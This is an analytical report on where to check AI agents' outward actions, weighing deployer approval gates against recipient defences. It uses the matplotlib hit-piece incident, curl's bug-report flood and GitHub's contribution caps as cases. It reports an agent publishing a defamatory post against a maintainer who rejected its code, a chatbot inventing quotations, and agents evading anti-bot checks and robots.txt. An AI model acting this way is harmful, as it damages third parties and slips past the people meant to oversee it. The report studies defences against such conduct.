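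Ranking lets through harm that looks minor to whoever does the ranking. The email to Rob Pike would probably have scored low, since it contained only praise. Ranking each action separately also misses harm that builds up over a series, such as an agent reading a password, writing it to a public file and then publishing the file. People also differ on what counts as risky. When Turan had a language model label the 125 actions from several points of view, it labeled 87 of them safe from the "pragmatic" view and only 45 from the "cautious" one. At those rates, if the company with 500 agents escalated every action not labeled safe, it would need about 13 reviewers under the pragmatic view and 27 under the cautious one.

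Many developers let other agents do the first round of review. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes one developer who ran separate passes for security, missing tests and needless complexity, because reviewing everything at once tended to produce generic advice. Others used models from several companies to check each other's work. Agent review leaves people with fewer cases to check, but it lets through mistakes that the models share. Reid and colleagues warn that a model acting as a judge may make the same errors as the agent it evaluates.

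Random sampling doesn't require predicting which actions are risky, and it works best against mistakes that an agent repeats. Suppose an agent keeps emailing the same false claim to charities, and a reviewer checks a random 5% of its emails before they go out. On average, 19 emails go out before the reviewer sees one. If the reviewer notices the problem only 60% of the time, about 32 go out before it is caught. A single harmful action has a 95% chance of going unreviewed at this rate. Sampling is therefore useful for estimating how often an agent causes harm, but it gives any particular recipient little protection.

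Reviewers can also handle similar actions in batches. Someone who sees 50 thank-you emails in one list has to understand their purpose only once. The list also shows that the agent is about to write to 50 strangers, which separate requests would not show. However, a reviewer who skims the list can easily miss a recipient who should not be on it, and one careless click sends all 50 emails.

Reviewers can cover more work by approving a plan once instead of approving each action. If each of the 500 agents submitted one plan a day and a person spent five minutes on it, the company would need about seven reviewers. The agent's later choices would still go unchecked unless the plan set limits that software can enforce. For example, a plan might allow 20 emails, only to existing customers, and a fixed rule could block the 21st. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends fixed rules for violations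 that software can establish with certainty, such as an action that lacks a required approval. Such rules would still let through an unwelcome email that stays within the limits.

Finally, a deployer can delay steps that are hard to undo. Experienced users already rely on being able to step in. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Holding outgoing messages for an hour would give people time to stop an email before it leaves, and would let reviewers spread a busy morning's messages over the day.

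A delay helps only if someone looks at the message before the hour is up, or if a warning arrives in time. The deployer also has to decide what happens if nobody looks. If the message goes out automatically, an overloaded reviewer lets it through by doing nothing. If it stays on hold until someone approves it, the delay is an ordinary approval gate with the same queue.

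## What can each side see that the other cannot?

Reviewers cannot learn everything they need to know just by taking more time. However long Sage's staff study a proposed email, only the stranger who receives it knows whether it is welcome, and that stranger does not know what the deployer asked the agent to do. The best place for a check depends partly on who has the information to tell harmful actions from harmless ones, and partly on who has a reason to use it.

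### Can a model recognise a phishing email?

The best-known argument for checking at the receiving end is about AI models in general and predates most of today's agents. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) starts with phishing, in which an attacker emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful file or web page. The email might mention an urgent deadline on the recipient's project and ask them to click a link. Colleagues send each other emails like this every day. The malicious part is the page it links to, and the attacker doesn't need to show that page to the model that writes the email. A model could rule out helping with phishing only by refusing to write emails at all, which would also block marketing and other legitimate work.

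Better training doesn't solve this, because the model lacks the information needed to distinguish a phishing email from an innocent one. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish this problem from jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its own rules. They think developers may be able to fix jailbreaks, but a request for a persuasive email doesn't break any rule. However strict the developer makes the model, it will write some phishing emails and refuse some innocent ones. They conclude that defences against misuse should sit mainly where attackers use the output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which also work on emails that people write themselves.

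Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns deliberate misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and to attacks that hide instructions in what a model reads. They also accept that a model should refuse to produce some material, such as sexual images of children, because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They first included nonconsensual sexual images as another example, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether someone consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor think that is worthwhile, whereas blocking all emails would be hard to justify. A check with too little information to judge each case can still make sense if its false alarms do little harm.

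Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also allows for some checks at the origin. A company that hosts a model can review an account's whole history, possibly hundreds of requests, and compare it with an attack that has already happened. They consider this far easier than judging each request as it arrives, and they would require hosts to monitor and report misuse.

In the phishing example, an agent that both builds the fake login page and sends the email has the incriminating context in its own record, where an automated reviewer could find it. But an attacker can have one agent build the page and another send the email, so that neither agent's record shows both steps.

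Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the wider system or the setting where people use it. O'Keefe thinks that choosing well takes skill and that blanket statements excluding either option don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that work on models isn't useless, so the two sides differ mainly over where to intervene by default.

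Results from 2026 support each side on different problems. In Trajectory Labs' test with hidden instructions, most of the protection came from Anthropic's models themselves. But the automated reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested mostly failed because they lacked the relevant rules, and using a stronger model did not reliably fix this.

Developers can try to obtain the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying users' identities or institutional affiliations, which are harder to fake than a claim in a prompt. But knowing who the user is doesn't reveal what is behind the link in a particular email. Developers could also let the model see more of the user's data. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this would give software more access than it needs and expose personal data to theft.

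By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were writing less about the limits of models and more about what society should build around them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for a portfolio of defences that includes alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, as only one part. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and argue that it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on keeping those models out of the wrong hands. In a note on automated AI research the same year, Narayanan added that people don't need to be involved in every task if the overall process has enough points for oversight. The portfolio is close to O'Keefe's position, although it still puts more weight on defences outside the model.

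### Malice, mistakes and bad instructions

An approval gate does not protect anyone if the deployer running it is malicious. Someone running a phishing campaign will approve the phishing emails or not install a gate. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI, because they can download the weights of open models and run them without restrictions. Rescorla would focus on the downstream effects instead.

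When an honest deployer's agent makes a mistake, the deployer is much better placed to stop it than the system receiving the action, because the deployer knows the task and can compare each proposed action with it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an agent proposed deleting another person's files. The user knew whose files they had meant, but the storage system would have received only a valid command from an account with permission to delete.

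Knowing the task also helps when an attacker hijacks an honest deployer's agent by planting instructions in something it reads, because the resulting action has little to do with what the deployer wanted. Rescorla says current best practice is to assume that an agent will misbehave, with or without an attacker, and to limit the damage it can do. Deployers can do much of this themselves, since they decide which tools and accounts the agent gets.

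Binksmith meant well, and the agent that emailed Rob Pike did roughly what he had asked. Comparing the email with the instruction would have revealed no discrepancy, because the instruction was the problem. A deployer who gives too little thought to strangers when setting a task may make the same mistake when approving the agent's actions.

Recipients often can't tell fraud from an honest mistake. An invoice for work that nobody did looks the same whether a fraudster told an agent to send it or an honest company's agent confused two customers. The recipient has to check both, so it puts effort into investigating honest senders who could have caught the mistake themselves.

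### Comparing the two sides

The table describes what each party typically knows about an outward action and what it stands to lose.

| | Deployer | Recipient | Intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's task | Knows it | Seldom knows it | Seldom knows it |
| What the recipient owns and allows | Knows only what is public or what the recipient has shared | Knows it best | Knows the settings the recipient has chosen |
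| The agent's other actions | Can log nearly all of them | Sees those that reach it | Sees those that use its service |
| The total from all senders | Sees its own agents' share | Sees everything that reaches it | Sees traffic to many recipients |
| Loss if a harmful action gets through | Often small | Often most of it | Varies |

Sometimes the recipient cannot recognise the harm. The auditor in Hossain and colleagues' scenario would have received an ordinary-looking file from a client, with no reason to suspect that the agent should have sent only summary totals. In other cases the deployer, as an outsider, may not know a crucial fact, such as that a server which looks idle runs the payroll once a month. The recipient can close part of that gap by publishing its rules, if agents or their deployers read them.

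Nobody sees everything agents do, but intermediaries often see the most. Clark and Blumenthal (2011), in *The End-to-End Argument and Application Design*, note that a mail filter may detect spam better if it can compare mail going to many recipients. An essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends that deployers assess the risks of their own uses of AI, not risks to the system as a whole. It points out that some of those wider risks come from interactions between products, which no single company can observe.

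Someone who knows about a danger may also have no reason to prevent it. The person who approves an outward action often loses nothing if it goes wrong. The unrequested phone call in Yan's experiment, for instance, would not have harmed the approver. Clark and Blumenthal distinguish between reliability and trust. A component can work exactly as designed and still be untrustworthy if the people who run it have different interests from the people who depend on it. Likewise, an approver can read every request carefully and still protect only the deployer's interests.

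Deployers do have some reasons to care about the people their agents contact. A shop whose agent pesters customers will lose some of them, and Sage changed its rules within a day of Pike's complaint. These reasons are weaker when the people contacted are strangers, can't tell whose agent contacted them, or each lose too little to complain.

Recipients have skewed incentives as well. They suffer when their checks miss a harmful action, but may never learn that they blocked a legitimate one. A charity that blocks every agent avoids a lot of nuisance, but may not find out about the donor whose agent couldn't get through.

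### The end-to-end argument

Network engineers faced a similar choice about where to put checks. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes copying a file from computer A to computer B. A disk may return the wrong data, a program may garble the file, the network may lose part of it, or either computer may crash. Engineers could add safeguards at every step, but the paper recommends a check at the end instead. Computer B reads its saved copy back from the disk and calculates a checksum, a short number derived from the contents. Computer A compares this with the checksum of the original and resends the file if they differ.

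This final check can catch errors from any step. A perfect network would remove only one source of error, so the check would still be necessary. More generally, "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" argues that only the applications at the two ends have enough information to carry out some functions completely and correctly. Earlier checks can improve performance but can't replace the final one.

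An incident at MIT showed the danger of relying on checks made along the way. One network checked data on every hop between gateways, the machines that connect local networks, so programmers assumed that transfers were reliable. But data was not checked while a gateway held it, and one gateway was swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million. This corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old printouts. A recipient that drops its own defences because deployers have approval gates would be making a similar assumption.

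The end-to-end argument supports a check by the recipient, since only Pike, who received the email, could establish that it was unwelcome. But the deployer is also an end, so the argument doesn't favour recipients over deployers. In a file transfer, comparing checksums works only because the sender, A, still has the original. Similarly, the deployer knows the agent's task and the recipient sees the result of its action, so a complete check needs information from both.

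Early checks also matter more as volume grows. Saltzer and colleagues consider a network that loses one message in every hundred. If losses are independent, a file split into 100 messages arrives intact 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times), and a file of 500 messages less than 1% of the time. Resending the whole file after each failure soon becomes impractical, so the final check works only if the network is already fairly reliable. Recipients face a similar problem if deployers leave all the checking to them.

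The file-transfer scheme works only if A can try again. Many outward actions don't allow that, and Saltzer and colleagues show why it matters with the example of speech. In a live call, a listener who misses a word can ask the speaker to repeat it, so some lost sound is acceptable. Someone playing back a recorded message can't ask, so it helps to get the recording right beforehand. They call their argument a guideline, "not an absolute rule".

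The scheme also assumes that both ends want the same result. Clark, who co-wrote the 1984 paper, revisited this assumption with Blumenthal. People accept email from senders they don't trust and often have a server in the middle filter it, partly because that server can stop a virus before it reaches a vulnerable computer. Clark and Blumenthal observe that, in practice, a function moves to the point that can perform it most reliably and efficiently.

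### A deletion and a thousand requests

For example, a contractor might ask an agent with access to a client's files to delete the drafts from a finished project. The agent selects a folder that also contains the client's only copy of some survey data. The contractor knows that the task covered only drafts and could catch the mistake by reading the list of files. The client's system would register an authorised account deleting a folder, which happens every day. Neither side can restore the folder once it is deleted, so an approval gate at the contractor's end is valuable. However, the approver may not realise how much is at stake, because only the client knows that no other copy exists.

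Suppose that 1,000 people each have an agent send one request for public records to the same town office in the same week. Each request is lawful and takes half an hour to answer. The office's four clerks can spend a combined 120 hours a week on requests, so the 500 hours of new work will take them more than four weeks. Any deployer who reviews a request will rightly approve it, because stopping one lawful request would be a false alarm. The office would therefore be overwhelmed even if all 1,000 approval gates worked perfectly.

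The office can see the total number of requests, as can any website that collects them on its behalf. If a single deployer had sent all 1,000, it could have seen the problem too. A developer whose model ran most of the agents might notice the pattern across accounts, but not if people used models from many companies.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible responses by the stage at which they reduce harm. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely, defence reduces the chance that the use causes the initial harm, and remedy limits the impact afterwards. In the paper's example, a criminal uses AI to send phishing emails to a company's staff. The company can make staff contact details harder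 to find (avoidance), train staff to spot phishing and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files (defence), and keep false documents on its servers to mislead whoever ends up with stolen files (remedy).

The colleague's approval is a human approval gate on the recipient's side, so these gates aren't limited to the origin. A recipient can require approval for the few things it most needs to protect. The client in the deletion example could require one of its own employees to confirm any deletion of survey data. That employee would know there was no other copy and would have a strong reason to care.

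The same client could avoid a harmful deletion by not giving the contractor's agent the right to delete, or remedy one with a backup made beforehand. The records office has more time to respond. It could discourage casual requests with a small fee, use software to group duplicates, or hire temporary staff to clear the backlog. But a fee would also deter some people with good reasons to ask, and the office can't tell from a polite request how much the answer matters.

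### Resilience and who has to provide it

Bernardi and colleagues urge more work on these later stages because they expect AI development to become harder to control. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that. As more organisations become able to build capable models, some will leave out safeguards. Bernardi and colleagues compare adapting to AI with adapting to climate change, which complements cuts in emissions but doesn't replace them. They call a society's capacity to adapt "resilience".

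Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, add that restricting access to AI relies on a single chokepoint, which one breakthrough in cheaper training could undo. They contrast this with resilience, which spreads defences across society. Each deployer runs its own approval gate, so the gates are not a single chokepoint, but a recipient with no defences still depends on the gate of every deployer whose agent might reach it.

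In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that defences at the receiving end "impose a great cost on the rest of society". For example, everyone now has to judge whether a realistic video is genuine. They thought developers, who profit from AI's beneficial uses, had a moral duty to bear some of the cost of its harmful ones, but they saw no legal tool to make them do so.

Organisations with the least money and expertise will probably find these costs hardest to bear. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among those with weak defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks. They call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming, partly because resilience needs funding and cooperation from many bodies, whereas the executive branch can restrict a few AI companies by itself. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators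 of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks.

Governments could at least find out where defences are weakest. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a method for assessing a country's vulnerability and resilience to advanced AI. It argues that such assessments are needed because testing a model before release is a poor guide to the harm it will cause. The town records office could use an assessment like this to argue for more money. Until the money came, its clerks, already a month behind, would have to design the new defences themselves.

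## What can recipients do about unwanted agents, and what does it cost them?

The clerks could start with existing tools. Websites, payment companies and software projects have always had to deal with strangers, and most of their tools also work on agents. These tools differ in how much they rely on the sender's honesty.

| Tool | What it stops | Does it need honest senders? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed identity | Impostors using a known agent's name | Yes, unless the recipient refuses everything unsigned |
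| Disclosure that the sender is an AI | Agents whose deployers admit to using them | Yes |
| Rate limits | Floods from one account or address | No, but a sender can use many accounts |
| Narrow permissions | Actions the recipient has not allowed | No |
| Admission rules for newcomers | Throwaway accounts | No, but a patient sender can wait |
| Deposits and challenges | Senders who gain little from each attempt | No |
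| Holding periods | Quick gains, and harm that someone notices in time | No |
| Reversal | Lasting damage, where an undo exists | No |

### How can a recipient tell whose agent it is?

Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, lets an agent sign each request it makes to a website. The company running the agent creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website. The agent uses the secret key to create a signature covering the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time. The site fetches the published key and checks the signature. An impostor without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, and a signature copied from one site fails at another. Mail providers already check the domains of incoming email in a similar way.

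Card networks have their own schemes for shopping agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also uses signed requests, so a shop can check whether Visa has approved an agent and whether it has come to browse or to buy. With Mastercard's Agent Pay, a registered agent pays with a token that replaces the card number and that only that agent can use.

A valid signature shows whose key signed the request, but not whether the request is welcome. The AI Village emails annoyed people even though the emails openly named the project. Signatures let a recipient remember how an agent behaved and set rules for it without worrying that another agent is using its name. A site can also refuse all unsigned requests, but it will lose visitors it wants unless most legitimate agents sign.

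*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that only seven published stable names and network addresses that a site could use to verify them. For 21, it found no documented practice of telling outsiders by default that they were dealing with an AI. Business platforms generally left that disclosure to their customers. The makers of six products said their crawlers obey robots.txt, a file listing which automated visitors a website accepts, but agents carrying out a user's task often ignored it. BrowserUse advertised that its agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human."

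The Index counts what companies publish about their products. This shows what information websites have to work with, but not what share of agent traffic identifies itself. Leon Staufer, who worked on the Index, says in University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that site operators can no longer tell a person from a legitimate agent or a bot copying their content. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) adds that this makes it harder for shops to detect fraud and to work out who is responsible when an order goes wrong.

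### Barriers that don't rely on honesty

In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails from senders that described themselves as autonomous AI agents. The first appears in Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The agent that sent it had a rented server, $4.75 in a cryptocurrency wallet and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. Its instructions forbade it to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. Identity checks had blocked it "zero times in twenty hours" because other barriers stopped it first.

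Several social networks showed the agent captchas, puzzles meant to tell people from software. GitHub, the largest code host, refused its data-centre address. A discussion site deleted its post because the account was less than seven days old. Payment services were no use because they would have taken about two days to pay out.

These barriers worked even though no one had identified the sender. The payment delay outlasted the agent's deadline, but a deployer with a month to spare could have waited. An agent using an ordinary browser on a home connection would have been refused less often. This is one sender's account of itself, and Schneier accepted that a person might have been posing as an agent.

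The agent also complained that it was refused just like a bot that didn't disclose it was an AI, even though it announced this in every post. If so, deployers have no reason to disclose. A site could encourage disclosure by offering declared agents a separate access route with a low daily limit and blocking any undeclared agents it catches.

The second email described a survey of sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites. Of 257 sites that required an application, eight had added an instruction meant only for bots. The largest of these sites told any bot to ignore the rest of the form and type the answer to 24 + 24. People skip this instruction, but a careless model answers "48", which reveals that it is a bot. Another site hid its instruction in characters that people can't see. These traps take almost no effort to set, but they work only until models learn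 to ignore them.

Recipients have more control when an agent needs an account on their systems. They can issue a login that opens one folder, allows reading but not deleting, and expires on Friday. The agent can't exceed those limits, whatever its deployer told it to do. Narrow permissions don't help with an inbox that anyone may write to, and open-source software projects have had most of their trouble with inboxes of this kind.

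### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Maintainers review the changes that outsiders propose, which GitHub calls pull requests. In February 2026, as Willison (2026) recounts, an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement for a task labeled "Good first issue". Shambaugh saw that the account belonged to an agent and closed the pull request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

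In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for the refusal. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to protect its volunteers' time. He had also set the task aside to help beginners learn, and had spent longer describing it than the change itself would have taken him. The maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone.

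The project's rule kept out all of the agent's code, but Shambaugh was harmed by what the agent published elsewhere, which a maintainer can't refuse. About a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its post and not to his reply.

Shambaugh spent hours that day writing his side of the story. Unlike most targets, he already knew how such agents worked and understood that the 1,100-word attack did not come from an obsessive person who might hurt him. He wrote that the next thousand people would not be ready.

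Shambaugh's website blocks AI systems from reading it, and this defence may have made matters worse. When the news site Ars Technica covered the story, it printed quotations that he had never written. He suspects that a reporter asked a chatbot for quotes and that it made them up when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had generated the quotations.

The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, according to its activity log. The attack appeared eight hours in. Its deployer came forward anonymously later that month and, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, called the project a "social experiment". The deployer ran the agent on OpenClaw, a free program for building agents, and switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything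 it did.

The agent did sometimes report back to its deployer. When it mentioned a comment on its code, the deployer usually replied "you respond, dont ask me", according to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a partial copy of Shambaugh's fourth post on the incident. The deployer claimed not to have read the attack before it went online. An approval gate would have given them the chance to read it first, but the closest thing the agent had to one was asking the deployer, and they had been telling it not to ask.

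### How curl dealt with a flood of bug reports

Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and servers. In April 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, credits the scheme with finding 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, for which it paid more than $100,000. He writes that in most years over 15% of reports were real. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people began submitting chatbot output without checking it.

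Many of these reports looked convincing. In *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier (2026) retells Stenberg's story of a May 2025 report that described an attack in detail and included a log from a debugging tool. The function it named did not exist in curl, and the log was fabricated. Rewards ranged from $500 to $10,000, which gave reporters a strong incentive to call their findings critical.

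Stenberg first tried requiring every reporter, from May 2025, to say whether they had used AI. Those who said yes could expect "proof of actual intelligence follow-up questions", as Willison quotes him. Reporters admitted it in three or four cases and then stopped. Because only those who admitted using AI faced extra work, the experiment can't show how many people would disclose without that deterrent. Stenberg also banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Curl ended its rewards on 31 January 2026.

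It is hard to tell how much that helped. In early February Stenberg saw little difference. Later he found that reports had dropped substantially, but curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne, a specialist platform, to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne in March because GitHub lacked features it needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports. The number of reports then rose above its old level.

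In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk reports were no longer a problem and that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%, although nearly every reporter now used AI. Reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he attributes the change mainly to better tools. This explanation fits the timing better than the end of the rewards does, since maintainers of many other projects told him they saw the same trend.

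Better reports made more work for the team. In 2025 it could dismiss at least 95 of every 100 reports. Now about 15 of every 100 are real, and for each of those somebody has to write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish a warning. In May, Stenberg said he was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was spending nearly all his time on them, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

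Rejecting a report can take months too. One reporter appealed after curl declined to add a flaw to CVE, the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. MITRE, which handles such disputes, asked Stenberg for his reasons in February, May and June before it agreed with him.

The curl project then accepted no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with paid support (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). Afterwards, Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, reported that the maintainers had felt immediate relief and that no emergency had occurred. He had expected that some worried companies might sign up for support, but none did.

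This was partly luck. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the report had come on 1 July, it would have waited a month.

On 26 October curl began asking people to file low and medium-severity reports in public, where anyone can help assess them. More than 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. Stenberg conceded that public filing gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix, but he saw no way to avoid this if the project was "to not drown".

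### How code hosts restricted contributions

Other projects had more trouble with proposed code than with bug reports. In February 2026, GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) attributed this to contributions becoming easier to write but not to review. The same month, GitHub (2026) let projects switch off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, people who already have permission to change the code.

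In June, GitHub added a milder option that lets a project cap the number of pull requests each outsider may have open at once. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that requests from a user's agents count towards that user's cap, which removes the advantage of running several agents from one account. Projects can exempt contributors they trust, and the cap did not count drafts (GitHub, 2026). GitHub later also let projects restrict bug reports to collaborators, and it let organisations cap pull requests across all their projects at once (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, GitHub, 2026).

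The terminal program Ghostty went further and moved towards contributions by invitation, and a tool called Vouch admits only people a trusted maintainer has vouched for. OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked Shambaugh, also had to build bots to fight spam in its own pull requests.

As evidence that the caps work, GitHub offers praise from three projects but no before-and-after counts. A maintainer of AutoGPT, another agent project, said the cap had "helped us want to review pull requests again." GitHub also notes that developers now merge more than 90 million pull requests a month, up from about 25 million in January 2023. But somebody accepted each merged request, so this figure is a better measure of growth in useful work than of growth in junk.

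A per-project cap on pull requests would not have stopped the agent at matplotlib, which started the quarrel with a single pull request. It also does not restrain a sender who opens one request in each of several hundred projects. GitHub says it is exploring controls that work across projects.

### What a thousand submissions cost

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 submissions, each using 10 cents of computing, so the sender pays $100. If a person needs five minutes to judge each one, the recipient spends 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours. At $40 an hour, that costs the recipient $3,333, about 33 times what the sender paid.

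The gap is wider for security reports, since GitHub says each one took curl hours to check. Even at one hour per report, checking 1,000 reports would cost $40,000. The sender would make five times the outlay if just one of those 1,000 reports earned curl's minimum reward of $500.

Sending one message each to 1,000 different people takes the same 83 hours of recipients' time. Because each person loses only five minutes, nobody has much reason to complain or build a defence.

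A deposit could change the sender's calculation. Assume the recipient returns the deposit when a report is real and keeps it otherwise. Ignoring the cost of writing the report, a sender who cares only about money will submit it when:

Chance of acceptance × reward > chance of rejection × deposit

If an accepted report earns $500 and a rejected one forfeits a $21 deposit, a reporter with a 4% chance of acceptance expects to gain $20 and lose slightly more, so reporting is unprofitable. A reporter with a 15% chance expects to gain $75 and lose about $18. A small deposit can therefore deter careless reporters while keeping better ones.

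The result depends on whether there is a reward. A reader of Brockmeier's article proposed a $10 fee, with $20 back for a real bug. Reporters would then need to be right half the time to break even, and someone who is right 15% of the time would lose an average of $7 per report. Stenberg decided against charging a fee because international payments and refunds create extra work, and some people with genuine findings would be unable or unwilling to pay.

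Recipients can also use AI to filter what they receive. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 submissions are worth reading, and a filter blocks 90% of the rest but also 10% of the good ones. A person then has to read 180, which takes 15 hours instead of 83, but ten good submissions go unread. Filtering helps less for a project like curl, where good reports cause most of the work.

### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

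Curl's figures for 2026 give a rough idea of how much work defenders now face. In May, about halfway through a release cycle, the team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities to announce with the next release, a record for the project. Stenberg expected the year's total to reach thirty before the end of June and at least twice that by December. He said the backlog grows unless the team handles reports about as fast as they arrive. In April he had warned that some projects would struggle to keep up without more maintainers.

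Money and staff make a large difference. A reader of Stenberg's April post pointed to Mozilla, which had removed 271 defects before one release of its Firefox browser. Mozilla employs engineers to do this. Brockmeier reports Stenberg as saying that the median open-source project has a single maintainer, often working in their spare time.

The backlog might be temporary. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, commented on the same post that some of the reported bugs were more than ten years old, and that the team might receive fewer reports after clearing them. Stenberg was less sure, because the tools keep improving and programmers keep adding new flaws. After developers fix a flaw, users still have to install the new version.

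The backlog suggests that recipients may lack the capacity to check agents' actions where they land. The reports that curl's maintainers receive are mostly of high quality, come through the proper channel and concern a subject the maintainers are experts in. A charity or a town office sorting through messages from agents would have none of those advantages.

### Who gets wrongly refused, and who can't defend themselves?

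Any barrier against agents also stops some people the recipient would want to hear from. A blind person may ask an agent to fill in a form because the form works badly with a screen reader. The website may be unable to tell that agent from a spammer's. A captcha could stop it, and a trap like the one on Lemmy could reject the application even though a real person wanted to join. Courts are already considering whether a site may turn away an agent that acts for one of its own customers.

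People who write with AI's help face a similar risk. Stenberg told his audience that he recognises AI-written reports partly by their politeness and "all perfect English". If a researcher found a real flaw and used a chatbot to polish their writing in a second language, their report would show both signs.

Rules based on reputation hurt newcomers most because they haven't built one yet. GitHub admits that its restrictions can hurt first-time contributors acting in good faith. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) describes a discussion in which one developer called the February settings "anti-OSS", meaning hostile to open-source software. The developer asked GitHub to let projects block only requests from agents, which would require GitHub to recognise agents. GitHub instead plans to let projects lift the caps automatically for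 people with older accounts or earlier accepted work, but this would still leave out newcomers.

Recipients can avoid some of these errors by judging the submission instead of the sender. Stenberg now asks reporters for a short opening paragraph in their own words, a script that reproduces the problem and, if possible, a fix. He says it hardly matters whether a person or an AI found the flaw. Requiring a working script moves much of the checking back to the sender, and a maintainer can run the script without guessing who wrote it. This suits software, where a claim often has a clear test, but not messages such as thank-you emails, because no script can prove that an email is welcome.

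Curl could try one defence after another because it has paid developers, supporting customers and a sponsor that handles its 75 terabytes of web traffic a month, most of it from bots. A lone maintainer with five spare hours a week would need almost 17 weeks to read 1,000 submissions at five minutes each. That maintainer can realistically use only the defences an intermediary provides, and often only those that are on by default. GitHub's caps are optional, so a maintainer has to know they exist to turn them on.

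### How can a complaint stop an agent?

A recipient who can't keep an agent out may try to have it stopped. The recipient then has to find someone who can identify the deployer or switch the agent off, and that person has to act. In the AI Village case, where the email named the project, this took about a day.

Shambaugh did not know who owned the agent, so he published a request for the owner to come forward and prove ownership by posting a secret code through one of the agent's accounts. The complaint evidently reached the deployer, who responded by telling the agent to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack. The Decoder reports that Shambaugh also asked the deployer to shut it down, and that the agent's GitHub account later became inactive.

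The model developers were poorly placed to help. Each had seen only part of the agent's work, and if one had cut it off, the deployer could have switched to another developer's model. GitHub was better placed because it hosted both the agent's code and its blog. Suspending the account would have stopped both, although the deployer could have opened a new one.

Reliable identification would make complaints easier to direct. AI Frontiers argues for agent IDs that link an agent's actions to a registered record, because people harmed by an untraceable agent have no recourse. A Web Bot Auth signature provides part of this by identifying the company that holds the key. If thousands of customers run agents through that company, it still has to work out which customer sent the agent. The record need not be public, because the company could forward complaints without naming the customer. This would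 protect people who have good reasons for anonymity.

Somebody also needs the authority to act on the complaint. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents within one organisation, agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, and agents on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. A shared environment such as a marketplace can require every deployer to accept a complaints procedure before trading, and can suspend those who ignore it. On the open internet, a recipient depends on whichever host or provider is willing to act. Shambaugh wants rules that would make agents identifiable, hold the people who run them liable, and require platforms to enforce both.

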